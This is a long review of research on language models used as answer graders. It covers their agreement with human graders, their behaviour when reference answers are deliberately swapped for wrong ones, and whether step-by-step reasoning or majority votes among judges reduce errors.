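Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, tested judges on three datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B each answered 100 questions from every dataset, and three graduate students graded all 900 answers. The same three models then served as judges.

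In a much larger comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions about technical documents, company reports and other texts. Three people graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for an answer that covered only part of the reference. Each judge graded every answer twice, with the answer and the reference in the opposite order the second time, and its score was the average of the two.

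Ho and colleagues had eight systems answer questions from four reading-comprehension datasets, and compared three judges with human graders on 1,288 answers. They report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For right-or-wrong verdicts, a positive correlation is never lower than kappa, and the two are close if the judge and people mark similar shares of answers correct.

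The table compares these results with the two earlier ones. The human figures for Badshah and Sajjad are Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders:

| Study | Task | Judge | Answers graded by people | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | TriviaQA | Llama 3 70B | 3,600 | pi 0.96 with the majority | pi 0.88 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | TriviaQA | Three models | 300 | kappa 0.85–0.97 | kappa 0.69–0.93 |
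| Badshah and Sajjad | HotpotQA | Three models | 300 | kappa 0.91–0.96 | kappa 0.71–0.90 |
| Badshah and Sajjad | TruthfulQA | Three models | 300 | kappa 0.74–0.81 | kappa 0.63–0.78 |
| Han and colleagues | Questions about documents | Mixtral 8x22B, the best of 54 | 1,994 | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.81 |
| Han and colleagues | Questions about documents | GPT-5-chat | 1,994 | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.72 |
| Ho and colleagues | Reading comprehension | Qwen 2.5 72B | 1,288 | one person per answer | correlation 0.85 |
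| *Beyond Case Law* | Fire-safety law | GPT-4o | answers by GPT-4o | kappa 0.88 | kappa 0.74 (88.3%) |

Chandak and colleagues found that, on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, the best judges given a reference answer agreed with human graders at a rate within the range of agreement among humans. Han and colleagues found similar results.

### Harder tasks for people and judges

Judges agreed least with human graders on TruthfulQA, where the graders also agreed least with each other. All three students gave the same verdict on 82–86% of the TruthfulQA answers, compared with 93–99% for the other two datasets. A judge can't agree closely with graders who disagree among themselves, so a kappa of 0.75 on TruthfulQA may be a better result than 0.80 on TriviaQA.

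Han and colleagues found a kappa of 0.80 between human graders, which is also well below the agreement on short quiz answers. The answers in their study were often longer, and graders could also disagree about partial credit. Four judges matched or slightly exceeded the human figure. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and wonder whether they are more reliable than people or are missing subtleties.

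If every answer is either right or wrong, and each person independently misgrades 5% of them, two people agree 90.5% of the time, but a judge that never makes a mistake agrees with each person 95% of the time. An excellent judge should therefore agree with people clearly more often than they agree with each other. A judge that agrees with people only as often as they agree with each other is probably about as error-prone as one person, which is good enough for many purposes but isn't evidence of superhuman grading.

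Han and colleagues classify another 23 judges as "human-like" because their kappas lie within one standard deviation of the human average. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs, since there were three people, so small differences around the threshold mean little.

Newer and larger models didn't always agree more closely with human graders. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had a kappa of 0.81, against 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.72 for GPT-5-chat. Even Qwen3-4B, at 0.75, scored higher than GPT-5-chat. Kappa doesn't show whether GPT-5-chat was stricter than people, more lenient, or gave partial credit differently. All the judges used the same prompts, and other prompts might have suited some of them better.

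### The share of right answers

Kappa and pi also depend on how many of the answers are right, and small samples make this worse. On HotpotQA, people accepted 96 of the 100 answers by Llama 3.1 70B. The three judges' kappas for this system were 0.88, 0.85 and 0.71, but the best and worst judges probably differed on only two or three verdicts. A judge has a kappa of 0.88 if its only error is wrongly rejecting one answer, 0.85 if its only error is wrongly accepting one, and 0.71 if its only errors are wrongly rejecting three.

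Systems on the same benchmark can also differ greatly in accuracy. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents remember long sequences of actions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Accuracy, as measured by this judge, ranges from 12% for one memory method to 72% for GPT-5.2. Differences this large can change pi even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepted 96% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, as GPT-4 Turbo did on TriviaQA. For a system that was right 72% of the time, the judge would agree with people on 95% of answers, with a pi of 0.87. For a system that was right 12% of the time, agreement would still be 92%, but pi would fall to 0.68.

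For this reason, a single agreement figure is hard to apply to another benchmark. The two acceptance rates apply somewhat better because they don't depend directly on the share of right answers, though they can still change with the kind of mistakes that systems make.

### Dates, numbers and job titles

Ho and colleagues broke down their results by type of answer. The table shows how well the verdicts of their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, correlated with people's:

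| Type of answer | Answers | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 1.00 |
| Number | 336 | 0.90 |
| Name | 464 | 0.86 |
| Other text | 160 | 0.86 |
| Place | 240 | 0.77 |
| Job | 72 | 0.35 |

Each question had eight answers, one from each system, so the perfect result for dates comes from only two questions and the poor result for jobs from nine. The job examples suggest a reason for the disagreement. In one, the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician" and a system answered "hip hop artist", which the judge accepted but people rejected. Another question was which profession two people shared. The reference was "actor", the system listed four more occupations, and the judge was again more lenient than people. These problems resemble the missing and extra monarchs in the Tudor example, and they can arise with any answer that has several parts.

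How Ho and colleagues chose their sample also affected the results. They started with 200 questions and dropped 39 because the reference was wrong, which removed many of the cases where a judge might have had good reason to disagree with it. The remaining questions seem to be harder than average for string matching. None of Llama 3.1 70B's 161 answers in this sample exactly matched the reference, compared with 61% of its answers on one of the full datasets and 34% on another, and this difference is very unlikely to be chance. Exact match had an average correlation of only 0.22 with human graders, which would probably have been higher on an ordinary sample.

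### What the graders saw and were told

The people in Ho and colleagues' study saw the passage that each question was about. At first the judges did too, along with six examples of graded answers. When the researchers left out the passage, Qwen's correlation with people rose from 0.85 to 0.91, and the other two judges improved as well. Leaving out the examples instead also helped, as the table shows:

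| Judge | Passage and six examples | No examples | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Comparing two short answers is a simple task, and Ho and colleagues think the extra text contributes little to it. This supports judging without context when the references are good, as they mostly were after the 39 questions were removed. Ho and colleagues recommend leaving out both the passage and the examples, but the published comparison changes only one at a time. The best combination may differ between judges.

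Asking the judge to decide what is true lowered its agreement with human graders. In one test, Badshah and Sajjad told the judges to accept a TruthfulQA answer if it described "the literal truth about the real world" and reliable evidence supported it. With this prompt, Mistral 7B's kappa with people fell from 0.72 to 0.56, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.77 to 0.66. The human graders had marked the answers for agreement with the reference, so a judge that followed the new instruction was doing a different task, and lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that its verdicts were less accurate.

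Human graders sometimes apply an instruction less literally than the judge does. One TruthfulQA question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the Moon, and the reference had "one small step for a man". When a system left out the "a", human graders accepted the answer but the judges rejected it. Badshah and Sajjad side with the judges because the question asked for exact words, but this still counts as a false rejection in the agreement figures.

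### Grading one's own answers

With a reference answer in the prompt, judges showed little sign of favouring their own answers. Ho and colleagues counted how often a model accepted one of its own answers that six other judges all rejected. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 5.8% of its answers that had failed exact match, while Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen models did so for less than 1%. The 8B model's higher rate could just mean that it is lenient with every system.

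Badshah and Sajjad also found that judges had no significant preference for their own answers. GPT-4o rejected 15% of its own correct answers about fire-safety law. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were lenient towards their own wrong answers, but less so when they had a human-written reference.

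## When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

Close agreement with human graders doesn't show how a judge reached its verdicts. When the reference is right, a judge that compares answers with it will give the same verdicts as one that relies on its own correct knowledge. To tell these apart, Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and checked whether the verdicts changed to match. A judge's belief here is the answer it gives or endorses without a reference.

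### Four cases from one question

Each question in the experiment has an original reference and an incorrect swapped reference. A language model writes two candidate answers, one to agree with each reference. Pairing each reference with each candidate gives four cases. A candidate counts as correct only if it agrees with the reference shown, so the required verdict in each case is known without further grading by people.

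One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor:

| Reference shown | Candidate answer | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan. | correct |
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell. | incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan. | incorrect |
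| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell. | correct |

None of this is hard. Even substring containment gets all four right.

With either reference, accuracy is the average over the two candidates. If T is the share of true answers that get the required verdict and S is the share of swapped answers that do,

accuracy = (T + S) / 2

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

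A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. On questions from NQ-open, GPT-4o gave the required verdict on 94.5% of true answers and 98.5% of swapped answers when it saw the original reference, for an accuracy of 96.5%. When it saw the swapped reference, the figures were 91.7% and 26.8%, for an accuracy of 59.3% and a gap of 37.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures). Nearly all of the loss came from the swapped answers, almost three-quarters of which GPT-4o rejected even though they repeated the reference it saw.

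Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-open, PopQA (facts about people, places and works of varying fame) and SciQ (science exam questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which groups questions by how quickly their answers change. They swapped references in two main ways. For a random swap, they labelled each answer by type, such as person or date, and replaced it with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that a person might give. For the question of who won the prize for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is "Joyce John II", and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the judges thought it was the right answer. The judges used SimpleQA's original grading prompt.

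### Thirteen judges on four datasets

The table shows the gap in percentage points for random swaps on all four datasets, and for plausible swaps on SciQ, where every judge had its largest plausible-swap gap. "Thinking" marks models trained to reason at length before they answer:

| Judge | NQ-open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
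| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
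| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Random swaps on SciQ lowered the judges' accuracy the most. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. The drops were smaller for GPT-5 (97.6% to 95.3%) and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B (99.0% to 85.2%).

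Some of SciQ's large gap may come from how the swaps work. The type labels cover categories such as people, places and dates, but SciQ's answers are mostly ordinary nouns such as "volcanoes", and only four were people. A random swap probably often replaced one noun with an unrelated one, which would make the references especially absurd. But SciQ also had the largest gaps with plausible swaps, so this can't be the whole reason.

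A judge can have a small gap and still grade poorly. With plausible swaps on SciQ, Llama 3.1 8B's gap is only 9.2 points, but its accuracy with the original references is just 73.2%. It accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers even though the prompt contained the right answer.

### What an accuracy of 50% means here

Half the verdicts being wrong looks like guessing, but a judge can arrive at 50% by following a consistent rule. Four simple rules give these results when the reference is swapped:

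| The judge accepts an answer if | True answer | Answer matching the swapped reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| it matches the reference | rejects | accepts | 100% |
| it is true | accepts | rejects | 0% |
| it matches the reference and is true | rejects | rejects | 50% |
| it matches the reference or is true | accepts | accepts | 50% |

With the original reference, the matching answer is also the true one, so all four rules give identical verdicts. High accuracy on an ordinary benchmark therefore can't show which rule a judge follows. The breakdown for random swaps on SciQ can:

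| Judge | True answers rejected, as required | Matching answers accepted, as required |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen3 30B mostly required an answer to be both true and consistent with the reference, so they rejected nearly everything. The small thinking model accepted an answer that met either condition. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored below 50%, so they followed the facts more often than the reference.

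When a real benchmark contains a wrong reference, no system can earn the point if the judge requires an answer to be both true and a match for the reference. If the judge accepts either, a system can earn the point by giving the right answer or by repeating the benchmark's mistake. Feng and colleagues designed FactForm, which checks facts after a mismatch, to accept either, so it would probably score about 50% on this test even when working as intended.

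### The evidence that belief is the cause

A judge might fail on swapped references because the prompt is confusing, rather than because the references contradict its own answers. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each judge the questions directly. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. GPT-4o, for example, gave "secularism" as the word for the separation of church and state, where the dataset has "separationism". On NQ-open, the gap nearly vanished for these swaps, so the judges can evidently follow a changed reference when it matches their own answer.

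This result is weaker evidence than it appears that belief influences the verdict. A judge's own answer is usually plausible, so the fair comparison is with plausible swaps. For the open models, those produced a gap of less than six points on NQ-open anyway. The original references in this test also contradicted the judge's answer. If belief alone decided the verdict, accuracy should have been poor with the original references and better with the swapped ones, but it was about the same with both. Perhaps the judges had low confidence in many of these answers and dropped them when shown a better one.

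Every judge had a larger gap when the researchers replaced people's names with very famous ones than with obscure ones, which fits the belief explanation. One swap has Dwayne Johnson playing the Elephant Man in place of John Hurt, and another gives Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. A model has enough information about Johnson to rule him out of that film, but it may have none that rules out Jeong Ji-u as Singh's father. Famous names also make the swaps look more ridiculous, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of strong knowledge from that of absurdity.

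On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that stay the same. The researchers suggest that models hold weaker beliefs about changing facts. A judge may also have learned that answers about these facts go out of date, which would make it more likely to accept a new one.

Judges behave very differently when they can't have a belief about the answer. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judges check the values that a software agent passes to another program, such as a hire car's identification number. No model could have learned that number in training. In 257 test cases, the researchers moved the correct value to a part of the record that the judge's input cut off, and left a wrong value in view. All four judges tended to prefer the wrong value, scoring the right one higher in only 27–40% of comparisons. With the correct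 value back in view, the judges distinguished it from wrong values with an AUROC of at least 92%.

The tasks and most of the judges differ from those in the swapped-reference test, so the comparison is loose. But other research also finds that models usually defer too much to what is in the prompt. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes judges that drift towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them, and treats the neglect of wrong references as an exception to this pattern. A judge's strong belief about the answer is a reasonable explanation for the exception.

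### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

If judges overrule the reference because nobody has told them not to, a clearer instruction should help. Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. One warned that the reference might differ from the judge's knowledge and added "Do NOT use outside knowledge, web access, or personal beliefs" to overrule it. Another contained graded examples with swapped references. Two more asked for step-by-step reasoning, either once or several times with a majority vote. The researchers also ran the prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues' study. These are GPT-4o's gaps:

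| Prompt | NQ-open, random | NQ-open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Graded examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
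| Reasoning with majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt | 34.0 | 22.9 | 74.3 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 21.1 |

The explicit instruction cut the gap for random swaps by 30–40% but that for plausible swaps by less than two points. The graded examples hardly helped with random swaps and slightly widened the gap for plausible ones. All the examples used the goalkeeper question, which may have been too narrow to teach a general rule.

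Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on every dataset. For random swaps, it widened the gap on NQ-open, SciQ and FreshQA but narrowed it on PopQA. Most PopQA questions ask "who", so a random swap usually replaces one person's name with another's, and the result still makes sense. Reasoning seems to help when the reference could be true and to hurt when it obviously can't be.

The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a correct verdict on a random swap to an incorrect one. In every case, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. For the Bing Russell answer, it recognized that the candidate matched the reference but marked the candidate incorrect because it judged both to be wrong and gave Shere Khan as the correct answer. Because the sample included only cases where reasoning had done harm, it shows how the failure happens but not how common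 it is.

Reasoning may do harm by leading the judge to state its own answer before giving a verdict. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found a similar effect in models answering questions rather than judging. When a single false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first gave their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models resisted the false sentence most on well-known facts.

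With Kamalloo and colleagues' prompt, which just asks whether the candidate is correct, GPT-4o had a gap of 74.3 points on SciQ. Its accuracy with swapped references was therefore at most 25.7%, so it mostly graded by the facts rather than the reference. For random swaps on FreshQA, the gap was 45.0 points with this prompt and 32.2 with EVOUNA's, which directs the judge to the reference answers. This supports the earlier guess that the two wordings explain why the same OpenAI model graded leniently in one study and strictly in the other, although GPT-4o is a newer model and the references here are false.

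GPT-4o was an unfavourable choice for these tests because it had the largest gap of all 13 judges on three of the four datasets with random swaps, and on all four with plausible ones. The researchers also didn't combine step-by-step reasoning with the instruction to use only the reference. Doing so might have prevented the kind of reasoning they found in the 50 cases.

### Whether stronger judges do better

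Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't fix the problem, which they see as a fundamental limitation of current judges. They are right that increasing model size doesn't fix it. On NQ-open with random swaps, the gap for Qwen 2.5 was 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 30.4 at 32 billion and 24.2 at 72 billion.

The paper's results for GPT-5 and the larger thinking model don't support its claim that the drop is "substantial" for all judges. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the SciQ answers that matched an absurd reference, while GPT-4o accepted 14.0%. GPT-5's drop never exceeded 2.8 points. On SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B dropped 49.3 points, while the thinking version, which is the same size, dropped 13.8.

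Both of the judges that did well were trained to reason before answering. Such training seems to differ from prompting a model to reason, since asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning widened its gap on the same questions. Training alone isn't enough, because the thinking version of Qwen3 4B still lost 40.0 points on SciQ. It accepted far more of the matching answers than the ordinary version did (92.7% against 18.3%) but rejected far fewer of the true ones (24.0% against 91.2%), so one kind of mistake largely replaced the other. Most likely, trained reasoning nearly removes the fault in a sufficiently capable model, but the evidence comes from only two model families, and the newest judge tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

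*Task Matters* predicts the opposite, that stronger models may be worse judges. In its judge experiment, GPT-4o and two people with expertise in language processing graded 50 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The average kappa between GPT-4o and a person was 0.79, against 0.90 between the two people. With only 50 answers, the margin of error for the first figure is roughly ±0.15, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had also tried several prompts and kept the one whose grades agreed best with people's, so 0.79 is probably slightly too high.

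GPT-4o was told not to check facts and to assume that the reference was correct, but it sometimes didn't follow these instructions. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference was "Yes". The system under test, which had been given a passage full of deliberately bad advice, answered that most tooth pain is easy to treat at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked this incorrect because the methods were dangerous, even though its instructions allowed false details as long as the main answer was right. The verdict doesn't show a conflict with the reference, though, because GPT-4o faulted the rest of the response and didn't dispute that the answer was yes.

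The prediction about stronger models rests on GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested only on answering questions. When they told it to ignore a passage and use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 followed the passage over its own belief, which is a serious failure but the opposite of a judge rejecting a reference it disagrees with. This suggests that as a judge it would follow a wrong reference too readily.

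Another test in the paper is closer to the judge's task, because the model had to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with the model's belief. The paper calls this the largest such drop, but its results table lists drops of about 36 and 46 points for two Qwen 2.5 models. So the data don't show that stronger models rely more on their beliefs, and the direct test of GPT-5 as a judge suggests that they rely on them less.

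Studies of newer models answering questions conflict on whether the models follow text that contradicts what they believe. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models documents that supported a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The GPT and Claude models kept to their own answers most often, whereas Jeripity Venkata found that such models nearly always followed a false sentence. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues used only questions that every model reliably answered correctly, while Jeripity Venkata included many obscure facts. Neither study gave the models a reference and a candidate answer to compare.

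### Is it sensible to reject an absurd reference?

One objection to the test is that it partly penalises judges for good sense. A teacher whose answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy would suspect a misprint and might refuse to mark by it. Lee and colleagues accept that some of their references look implausible, but reply that the judge's job is to follow its instructions by comparing the candidate with the reference, whatever it believes.

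That reply is only partly convincing for the standard prompt. SimpleQA's rules define a correct answer by its agreement with the reference but don't cover cases where the reference seems wrong. All three grades describe the candidate's answer, so a judge has no way to report a faulty question. A fourth grade for faulty questions would let people review them, but the researchers didn't test one.

Their reply is stronger for the prompt that explicitly ruled out outside knowledge. That instruction leaves no good reason to overrule the reference, however absurd, yet GPT-4o still had a gap of 22.5 points on NQ-open. Absurdity also doesn't explain GPT-4o's errors when the swapped-in reference was plausible. On SciQ, it accepted only 60.5% of answers that matched a plausible wrong reference, such as "glaciers" for what Iceland is made of.

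The objection explains more for the open models. Outside SciQ, their gaps for plausible swaps were all below six points, so most of their loss with random swaps seems to come from unreasonable references. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering. The models they tested followed the misleading document in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose documents make openly counterfactual claims.

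### Real cases that resemble the test

Ordinary mistakes in a benchmark most resemble plausible swaps. One of the faulty reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues corrected, written by GPT-4, gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 because of a sign error. The correct area is 3. A judge that can do the calculation has to choose between its own result and the reference.

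GPT-4o's most dramatic failure, rejecting an answer that matches a wrong reference, should be uncommon here. It can happen only if the system makes the same mistake as the benchmark, and Feng and colleagues found that answers matching a reference are rarely wrong. More often, the system gives the true answer and the reference is wrong. In that situation, on NQ-open with random swaps, GPT-4o rejected 91.7% of the true answers and Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74.1%. Two judges can therefore give the same correct system different scores, and the score is fairer from the judge that follows its instructions less closely.

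Ordinary grading shows only slight signs of the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, compared two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on 4,160 answers and found that they agreed on 98.2%. The study also examined some of the disagreements and noted that Gemini "occasionally draws on external knowledge".

A conflict can arise because either the reference or the judge's training data is outdated. If a dataset still gives Cleveland as Ohio's largest city and an older system answers "Cleveland", a judge trained on data that gives Columbus may reject the answer even though it matches the reference. If somebody updates a dataset after an election but uses a judge trained before it, the reference and the answer being graded may both name the new office-holder, and a judge that relies on its training data would reject a correct answer. The FreshQA results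 are somewhat reassuring, because judges followed the reference most on the facts that change fastest.

Datasets with deliberately false references most closely resemble random swaps. Some test whether a system can answer from a passage with altered facts, and others ask what would follow if some fact were different. Lee and colleagues name DisentQA and IfQA as examples. A successful system gives the counterfactual answer, which matches the false reference. If the judge doesn't see the altered passage, nothing in its prompt explains why the reference is false. A judge like GPT-4o would then tend to mark answers wrong when the system had done the task properly.

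## Whether reasoning, voting or trained verifiers reduce the errors

Most benchmarks contain few reference answers as absurd as "Bing Russell". On ordinary answers, a judge more often makes a mistake in the comparison itself, such as missing that two formulas are equal. Researchers have tried to prevent such mistakes by having the judge reason first, having several judges vote, and building specialised graders called verifiers.

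### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that must reply with one word cannot write out its reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write its reasoning before its verdict. Because this reasoning can go wrong by chance, self-consistency has the model respond several times and takes the most common verdict.

Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin (2024), in *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs*, tried both on models small enough for a single graphics card. They reused the 301 questions, 12 systems and human grades from Kamalloo's 2023 study. Their best open judge was Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how well its ranking of the 12 systems matched the human one:

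| Set-up for Zephyr | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, one response | 0.64 |
| Verdict only, three responses | 0.70 |
| Examples with reasoning, one response | 0.74 |
| Examples with reasoning, three responses | 0.81 |
| Examples with reasoning, nine responses | 0.82 |

GPT-4 with a plain zero-shot prompt reached 0.79, so the two techniques together brought Zephyr, a small open model, up to GPT-4's level. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, and the rise from 0.64 to 0.81 means that Zephyr ordered five or six more pairs correctly. Part of the gain attributed to reasoning may come from worked examples, because the set-ups without reasoning had none.

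A better ranking of systems doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. With worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the systems almost as people did (0.91), but its average error rose from 5.4 to 7.4 points. GPT-4 Turbo's average error fell only from 3.0 to 2.4 points.

The prompt also let the judge accept an answer based on either the reference or its own knowledge. For a question about who lived in Jamestown before the English arrived, the reference was "Uninhabited" and the candidate answered "Virginia Algonquians". Two of the judge's three responses accepted this answer based on the judge's own knowledge, and the third rejected it because it contradicted the reference. The majority verdict was true, but the outvoted response would have been correct under SimpleQA's rules.

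These results are mainly of historical interest because all the judges date from 2023 or earlier. In Lee and colleagues' later tests, models trained to reason were generally better than ordinary models at following swapped references, but asking GPT-4o to reason often made it worse at this.

### Two judges and a tiebreaker

Self-consistency takes a vote among responses from one model, so something false that the model learned in training can affect all of them. A vote among different models has a better chance of correcting the error. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) proposes a vote in which two judges grade every answer and a third is added only when they disagree, with the majority deciding. This takes fewer model calls than having three judges grade every answer.

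When the only verdicts are correct and incorrect, this always gives the same result as asking all three judges, because the third can't outvote two that agree. The saving therefore costs nothing in accuracy. If the first two disagree on a share d of the answers, the average number of calls per answer is

calls = 2 + d

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested the procedure under its former name. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B judged each answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo decided when they disagreed. They disagreed on up to 20.3% of a system's answers on TriviaQA and up to 44.3% on FreshQA, so the procedure needed at most 2.2 calls per answer on TriviaQA and 2.4 on FreshQA, compared with three if all three models judged every answer and one for a single judge.

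The judges graded answers to 300 questions from each of five datasets, and three graduate students graded the same answers against the references. Here is each judge's kappa with the majority of the students, averaged over four systems under test. DeepSeek V3 was not part of the vote:

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek V3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
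| HotpotQA | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| NQ-open | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The vote beat every individual judge, including the much larger DeepSeek V3. The values on TriviaQA are low partly because few of the answers were wrong. On FreshQA, Badshah and Sajjad report only macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. It averaged 0.89 for the vote and 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the three judges.

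Voting among three models can correct an error that only one of them makes, as an example from Mistral shows. A system correctly named Hermann Müller as the German foreign minister who signed the Treaty of Versailles, matching the reference answer. Mistral marked this wrong and gave Gustav Stresemann as the signatory. When given the same question to answer, however, it named Matthias Erzberger. Because Mistral's own answer was so inconsistent, two other models are unlikely to make the same error.

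### Why voting can't remove shared errors

Suppose each of three judges is wrong on a share e of the answers, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

majority error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e at 10%, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of the answers. Now suppose that 4% of the answers mislead every judge, perhaps because all of them learned the same outdated fact. Each judge still has a total error of 10%, so on the other 96% of answers it errs independently at a rate of 6.25%. A majority of three is then wrong on 1.1% of those answers, and the total is

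0.04 + 0.96 × 0.011 ≈ 0.051

| Number of judges | Majority error if all errors are independent | Majority error if 4% of answers mislead every judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 4.0% |

Adding more judges can't bring the last column below 4%. CLEV also doesn't flag these cases, because it stops once its first two judges agree.

The judges seem to have rarely made the same errors on NQ-open. If about half the answers were right, the kappas above correspond to error rates of roughly 7%, 10% and 10%. If the judges erred independently, their majority vote would be wrong on about 2% of answers, and the vote's kappa of 0.94 implies about 3%. The three models came from different companies, which probably helped. A panel from one model family might do worse.

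Time-sensitive questions are riskier. Badshah and Sajjad found that judges tended to accept wrong answers to them, and voting does not correct a tendency that all the judges share. For example, one FreshQA question asks when the Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but a judge accepted January 1, 2023, and wrote that it matched the information provided.

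### CompassVerifier: training a model to grade

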